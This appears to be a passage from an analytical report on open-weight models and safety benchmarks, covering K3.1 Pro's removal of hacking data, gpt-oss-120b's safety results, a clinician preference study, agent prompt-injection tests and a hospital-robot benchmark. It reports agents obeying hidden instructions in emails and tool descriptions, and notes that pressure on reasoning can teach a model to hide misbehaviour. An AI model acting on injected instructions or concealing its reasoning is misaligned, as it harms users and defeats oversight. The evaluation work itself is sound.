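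Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, object to drawing one continuous line through models from different years, because each test suits the models of its own time. They divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use separate tests for each. They find that in each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match the closed model that began the era. This differs from the lag in the table. Closed models keep improving during an era, so open-weight developers can match its first model sooner and still be just as far behind the current leader.

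### Removing what the model could learn about hacking

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The main protection was its limited skill, which more training would probably improve.

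Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of K3.1 Pro so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to concern that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

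| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves more than twice as many as K3. Without the cuts, the upgrade would have added 57 percentage points to K3's score, and the cuts reduced that gain by only about a sixth. A likely explanation is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and K3.1 Pro is very good at programming. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

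The safety measure lowers the model's score in any ranking that includes such a test. K3.1 Pro is behind DeepSeek's model in this table but would have been ahead without the cuts. In the item response formula with a slope of 1, falling from 90.5% to 81% lowers the capability estimated from this test by 0.8, nearly as much as the difference between models A and B in the earlier example. The effect on a general index is probably much smaller. The Intelligence Index has no hacking test, so K3.1 Pro would lose points there only if the cuts had also weakened its ordinary coding, and few voters on Arena would notice the cuts.

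Moonshot therefore lost little in the most-quoted rankings, and K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on the Progress Index. A developer who removed enough material to bring the score back to K3's level might lose much more, because the model could become worse at programming.

Removing the material has an advantage over training a model to refuse. Users can strip the guardrails from an open-weight model, as Semafor notes, but doing so reveals less if the model never learned the technique. However, anyone with the weights and enough computing power could train K3.1 Pro on the missing material, and Moonshot cannot recall copies already downloaded.

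## gpt-oss-120b and whether preferred models are safer

OpenAI had also removed dangerous material from an open-weight model's training data, more than a year before Moonshot did. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes filtering the pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. In an August 2026 study of 13 models, clinicians preferred gpt-oss-120b's answers to those of any other model, but 18% of their harmlessness ratings for it were failures. The researchers concluded that preference is a poor guide to safety, but their data support only a weaker claim.

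### Public weights and a private recipe

OpenAI published the InstructGPT recipe in 2022 but did not release the weights. In August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, though the model card describes the training only in outline. The model has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. OpenAI stored most of the weights at about four bits each, so the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

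OpenAI post-trained gpt-oss-120b using reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, one of its closed reasoning models, with problems from coding, math, science and other subjects. To teach refusals, it used *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the model's reasoning, because earlier research had found that such pressure can teach a model to hide its thinking while still misbehaving.

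OpenAI compared the result with o4-mini, another of its closed reasoning models.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| Safe answers about non-violent crime in realistic conversations | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 99.3% |
| Resisting a user who tries to override the system prompt | 78.0% | 91.7% |
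| Wrong answers to short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 78.2% | 75.0% |
| Wrong answers to questions about people (PersonQA) | 49.1% | 36.1% |

The two models resisted known jailbreaks about equally well, but gpt-oss-120b was worse at following the system prompt when a user contradicted it. This weakness matters in practice because a company that runs the model itself may rely on the system prompt to restrict what users can do.

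The model also guessed often. On SimpleQA, it answered 16.8% of questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, and declined to answer only 5%. OpenAI expected this from a smaller model without internet access. On HealthBench, which uses realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6 out of 100, nearly matching o3, though OpenAI warns that the model cannot replace a medical professional.

### What clinicians preferred

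*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) uses votes and ratings from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate language models. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made 26,804 blind comparisons, each time choosing the better of two answers to a medical question or case description.

They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. For harmlessness, a score of −1 or −2 means an answer could mislead someone or is dangerous, and the study counts either score as a failure. The study calculates Bradley-Terry scores from the votes. The paper's main table gives results for 12 of the 13 models.

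| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash* | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large* | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
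| Qwen-VL Max* | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o* | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

(An asterisk marks models that also answered questions about images.)

gpt-oss-120b scores 1.35 higher than Llama 3.3 70B. Since $\sigma(1.35)$ is 0.79, clinicians should prefer gpt-oss-120b in about 79% of votes between the two. But its failure rate for harmlessness is more than two and a half times that of Llama 3.3 70B.

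Other pairs of models fit the title less well. Elhassan and colleagues stress in their conclusion that the most preferred model failed 10.8 percentage points more often than a "more conservative" one. That model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a 7.2% failure rate and came second in the preference ranking. Its confidence interval overlaps with gpt-oss-120b's, and clinicians would be expected to choose it in about 48% of votes between the two. DeepSeek-Chat, in third place, had the lowest failure rate of all, so the second and third most preferred models were both among the safest in the table.

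### The models faced different cases

The failure rates are hard to compare because the models answered different questions. Users in different medical specialties chose models that suited their work, and some models got harder cases. Elhassan and colleagues point this out and warn against reading the table as a safety ranking.

The choice of cases could matter more than the choice of model. The harmlessness failure rate was 0.3% in endocrinology and 31.2% in pathology, while the models' overall rates ranged from 5.0% to 18.0%. If two equally safe models failed at exactly those specialty rates, one tested on half pathology and half endocrinology cases would fail 15.8% of the time, and one tested on one-fifth pathology and four-fifths endocrinology cases would fail 6.5% of the time.

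Hard cases affect a preference score less than a failure rate. Both models in a comparison answer the same question, so a hard case doesn't automatically count against either of them. But hard cases raise a model's failure rate even if every other model would have failed too. A model could therefore have both a high preference score and a high failure rate simply because clinicians gave it hard cases.

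Electrocardiogram cases cannot explain gpt-oss-120b's result. Answers about electrocardiograms failed on accuracy 86.9% of the time, but gpt-oss-120b handles only text and had no image cases. The study does not break down gpt-oss-120b's cases by specialty, so the model may still have had more than its share of pathology cases or long case descriptions.

Llama 3.3's perfect accuracy record is also weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for its average accuracy runs from 1.01 to 2.32 on a scale with a maximum of 2, and an interval that wide suggests very few ratings. The interval for its average harmlessness is much narrower, so the 6.8% figure is more reliable.

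### Recomputing the correlation

Elhassan and colleagues also plot each model's preference rank against its harmlessness failure rate and report a Pearson correlation of −0.61 and a rank correlation of −0.64. Since rank 1 is the most preferred model, a negative correlation would mean that preferred models tend to fail *more* often, which would be a much stronger finding than no relationship.

The paper's own table does not reproduce it. Ranking the 12 models by failure rate, from lowest to highest, and comparing this with their preference ranks gives squared differences that add up to 267.5. The rank correlation is then

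$$1-\frac{6\times 267.5}{12\times(12^2-1)}\approx 0.06$$

The Pearson correlation between preference rank and failure rate is 0.11, which is close to zero and positive, whereas the paper's figures are negative. Using preference scores instead of ranks also gives a correlation close to zero, at −0.06.

The missing thirteenth model cannot explain the difference. Even if clinicians had preferred it to all the others and it had failed every time, the Pearson correlation would have fallen only to about −0.44.

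Other discrepancies also suggest that parts of the paper rest on different data. The text mentions highly preferred models with negative average harmlessness scores, but all the averages in the table are positive. Another table lists harmlessness failure rates of 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones, although none of the 12 models has an overall rate above 18%. Perhaps the chart and some of the text come from an earlier version of the dataset.

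With so few models, a single one can change the result. Without gpt-oss-120b, the Pearson correlation rises to 0.34, which would mean that preferred models were somewhat safer. Among the seven models with no image cases, the rank correlation is −0.21 with gpt-oss-120b and 0.26 without it. For all 12 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

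A clinician could not have used this preference ranking to find the models with the fewest harmful answers, but the table gives no good evidence that preferred models are more dangerous.

### When the vote and the rating disagree

The study has better evidence in a smaller set of 5,168 comparisons in which the clinician who voted had also rated both answers. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same case, so unequal difficulty is not a problem.

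| Rating of the chosen answer compared with the rejected one | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Worse | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that 46.0% of votes showed no advantage in harmlessness (the sum of the last two rows in that column). But most of those votes were ties, which may mean that both answers were safe. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0), so preference and safety agreed closely on individual answers. When the accuracy ratings differed, they chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time.

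Preference and safety may agree less than this suggests, because the same person supplied the vote and the ratings. Someone who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything, including qualities they haven't examined carefully. A stricter test would have one group of clinicians vote and another rate the answers for harm.

A ranking of models can be misleading even when agreement on single answers is good. If both answers are dangerous, one still wins and raises its model's preference score. In the 42% of votes where harmlessness was tied, something other than harmlessness had to decide the winner.

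To find out what else influenced votes, the researchers tried to predict them from three groups of features. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the votes under the fitted model, and $\ell_0$ is the log-likelihood if every vote were a coin toss. A value of 0 means the features predict votes no better than a coin toss, and 1 means perfect prediction. The last column converts each value into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the clinicians' choices.

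| Features | $R^2$ | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and accuracy ratings | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, and ratings for clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusals and advice to seek urgent care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of them | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper concludes that "surface" features outweigh safety, but the difference in fit is small (0.588 for surface features and 0.551 for safety). The two groups also overlap heavily, since their separate values add up to more than the value for all features together. Completeness is not clearly a surface feature in medicine, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign may be dangerous. Still, adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the fit from 0.551 to 0.731, so presentation and thoroughness had their own influence.

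Refusals hardly mattered, whereas in Pasch's analysis of Arena they badly hurt a model's chances of winning. This is partly because only about 1.5% of the answers clinicians saw were refusals, which is too few to explain much of the overall variation in votes, even if a refusal usually loses.

Elhassan and colleagues propose a corrected leaderboard that reverses a vote whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer higher for harmlessness or accuracy. By the figures above, this would reverse at most 6.1% of the rated votes. The correction changed the order of the models, but it cannot help when both answers are harmful. Publishing each model's failure rate on a common set of cases would address that problem more directly.

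### gpt-oss-120b as an agent

A chat answer can mislead a clinician, but an agent can send an email or change a record itself. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b and other models as agents in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. In 1,998 tasks, the user made a harmless request, but an attacker had hidden instructions in something the agent would use, such as an email or a tool description. In another 1,878, the user was the attacker. A program then checked whether the harm had happened, for instance whether money had left an account. The researchers also gave each agent 2,806 harmless tasks.

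| Software | Model | Hidden attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | gpt-oss-120b | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
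| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

Attacks succeeded less often against gpt-oss-120b than against either of the closed GPT models in the same software, but Chen and colleagues found that it went along with most attacks and often failed to carry them out. It completed only 36.2% of the harmless tasks. In travel booking it completed none, so failed attacks there don't show that it was cautious.

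gpt-oss-120b is the only model in the table with a higher success rate on direct attacks than on harmless tasks. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty. The pattern is similar on the medical tasks, where gpt-oss-120b completed 35.8% of the harmless tasks and 62.1% of the hidden attacks succeeded. GPT-5.4 completed 86.1% of the harmless medical tasks, and 37.5% of the hidden attacks on it succeeded.

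A safety score that counts only completed harm will therefore make a weak agent look safer than it is, until someone makes the agent more capable. Reporting how often a model *attempted* the harmful task would distinguish models that avoid the task from models that try it and fail.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's software to OpenClaw cut the success rate of direct attacks from 58.8% to 38.6%, with little loss on harmless tasks. The researchers developed the attacks against a surrogate such as GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's software, which may have made them work better on similar agents.

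Chen and colleagues conclude that agents with open-source models are easier to misuse directly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits this conclusion because it did much worse than the two GPT models in OpenClaw. But gpt-oss-120b did slightly better than the closed models tested in the same software. Two open-weight models are too few to establish a difference between open-weight and closed models.

### Open-weight and closed models in a simulated hospital

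A larger comparison comes from Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or pushing a patient out of bed. The models replied with a plan made up of actions the robot could perform. A GPT-5.4 judge then decided whether the response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles. (The study does not list gpt-oss among its models.)

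The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Violation rates and over-refusal were almost uncorrelated across the 72 models, so low violation rates did not generally come from over-refusal.

Much of the gap reflects which models the researchers chose. The open-weight group includes models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters, and 17 of the 46 are from the older Llama 3 series or derived from it. Those 17 had an average violation rate of 80.7%. Newer models were safer in both groups, and larger ones were safer among the open-weight models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a violation rate of 93.3%, worse than most of the open-weight group.

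A regression on 45 open-weight models, with size and age as predictors, predicts a violation rate of 69.2% for a model of average size and age. The predicted rate is 10.5 percentage points lower for a model one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) and 13.0 points lower for a model one standard deviation newer. For a model that is both, it is 45.7%, still nearly twice the proprietary median.

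Size and age explain a good part of the gap but perhaps not all of it, since proprietary models still tended to have lower violation rates than open-weight models with the same release date. Nakao and Takemoto could not adjust for the size of proprietary models, because their developers don't publish it. A fair comparison would need open-weight and proprietary models of about the same ability and age. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, which may have hurt models that normally reason about safety before they act.

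Some of the instructions are also ambiguous. One tells the robot to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine. The dataset labels this as unauthorized, but a doctor could give the same instruction in an emergency. Models were generally worse at refusing instructions like this than at refusing theft or destruction, so the test partly measures whether a model checks who is giving the order.

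The hospital study collected no preference votes, but its results suggest why preferred models might often be safer. Newer and larger models tend to please people more, and in the study they also refused more harmful instructions. Preference and safety could therefore rise together in a ranking that mixes old and new models, even if neither affects the other.

### What model judges reward

When a language model supplies the preferences, researchers can change one feature of an answer and see how its score changes. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) did this with Arena-Hard's 500 prompts in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They first had four judge models rate each answer overall and on five criteria. The table shows how closely a model's average rating on each criterion followed its overall score.

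| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The 0.727 correlation for safety may be inflated, because the judge gave all these ratings in the same response and its overall impression could have affected each of them. The prompts also seldom gave a model an opportunity to do anything unsafe, and most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety can explain little of how those models ranked against each other.

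The more convincing test altered the answers of the best-scoring model. Reversing one important fact in each answer, for instance by changing "always" to "never", lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Tone and length therefore affected the score far more than a factual error did, although the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might catch more errors.

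Feuer and colleagues then compared preference scores with separate tests of safety and knowledge. They tested three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, before and after DPO on UltraFeedback, the preference data used for Zephyr.

| Fine-tuning data | DPO | Arena-Hard score | Safety | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | No | 4.3 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| Tulu | Yes | 12.4 | 51.0 | 24.5 |
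| Magpie | No | 18.0 | 43.9 | 23.6 |
| Magpie | Yes | 40.8 | 48.9 | 21.8 |
| UltraChat | No | 9.2 | 47.9 | 23.2 |
| UltraChat | Yes | 13.8 | 48.5 | 21.4 |

DPO raised both the Arena-Hard score and the safety score in all three cases, although only the Magpie model's safety gain is large. Across the six models, however, higher Arena-Hard scores did not go with higher safety scores. The Magpie model after DPO scored more than nine times as high on Arena-Hard as the Tulu model before DPO, but slightly lower on safety. The rank correlation between the two scores is −0.31, though with six models this could easily be chance.

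Preference training can therefore make a model both more popular and safer, but comparing models from different developers is still a poor way to tell which is safer. Knowledge fell after DPO every time, even though the judge's scores rose.

### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Comparing preferences with safety scores assumes that the safety scores measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this assumption in *Safetywashing*, using 26 chat models. They took the models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, rescaled each test to the same mean and spread, and found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination, which they call a capabilities score, captured 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated its rank correlation with scores on various safety and preference tests, arranged so that higher means safer or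 more preferred.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | A model judge's ratings of chat answers | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when a stereotype might mislead | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Human votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
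| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with a stereotype | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. By that standard, TruthfulQA and ETHICS are capability tests, even though they are labeled as safety tests. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

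This affects any attempt to show that preferred models are safer. If Arena and a safety benchmark are related only because both depend on capability, and the relationships are roughly linear, their correlation is the product of their correlations with capability. Arena's correlation would then be about 0.62 × 0.81, or 0.5, with TruthfulQA and about 0.62 × −0.67, or −0.4, with the sycophancy test. The same Arena ranking could be used to claim both that preferred models are more truthful and that they are more likely to flatter the user, when both results would come from capability.

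Researchers could check for this by comparing models of similar ability or by including the capabilities score in the analysis. Few comparisons of chat and safety ranks do either, and the one between AlpacaEval and safety scores for Olmo 3's rivals does neither.

A safety test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users are better off, whatever the reason. The objection is to treating the improvement as evidence of safety work. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

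In gpt-oss-120b's model card, OpenAI reports 90% accuracy on BBQ's clear questions and 87% on the ambiguous ones. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 89% on the clear questions but only 79% on the ambiguous ones. The ambiguous questions are more informative about bias, because a model can do well on the clear ones mainly by reading carefully.

### Safety rankings that change under attack

Safety tests also disagree about which models are safe. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with ordinary harmful prompts and then with five jailbreak methods, which reshuffled the ranking. Llama models seemed robust on basic content safety when harmful requests were direct, but their failure rates rose several-fold or more under attack. Claude models remained robust, and in some cases their failure rates fell.

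In the hospital study, by contrast, Llama models had the worst record of any family, even though no jailbreaks were used. The two studies tested different models and versions, and they also called for different forms of answer. A model may have learned to refuse a harmful question in conversation and still return a plan for a robot to do something harmful. Both results are valid, and averaging them would hide the weakness that matters for a particular use.

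Old tests can also become too easy. OpenAI reports scores of 96.7% to 100% for gpt-oss-120b on its standard set of forbidden requests and says the set no longer separates its recent models. On a newer set based on realistic conversations, the scores ranged from 69.2% to 96.7%. Tong and colleagues found that nearly all models did well on familiar kinds of harmful content but had more trouble with autonomous agents, scientific research and control of physical machines.

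People can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, so a safety rank describes only the copy that researchers tested.
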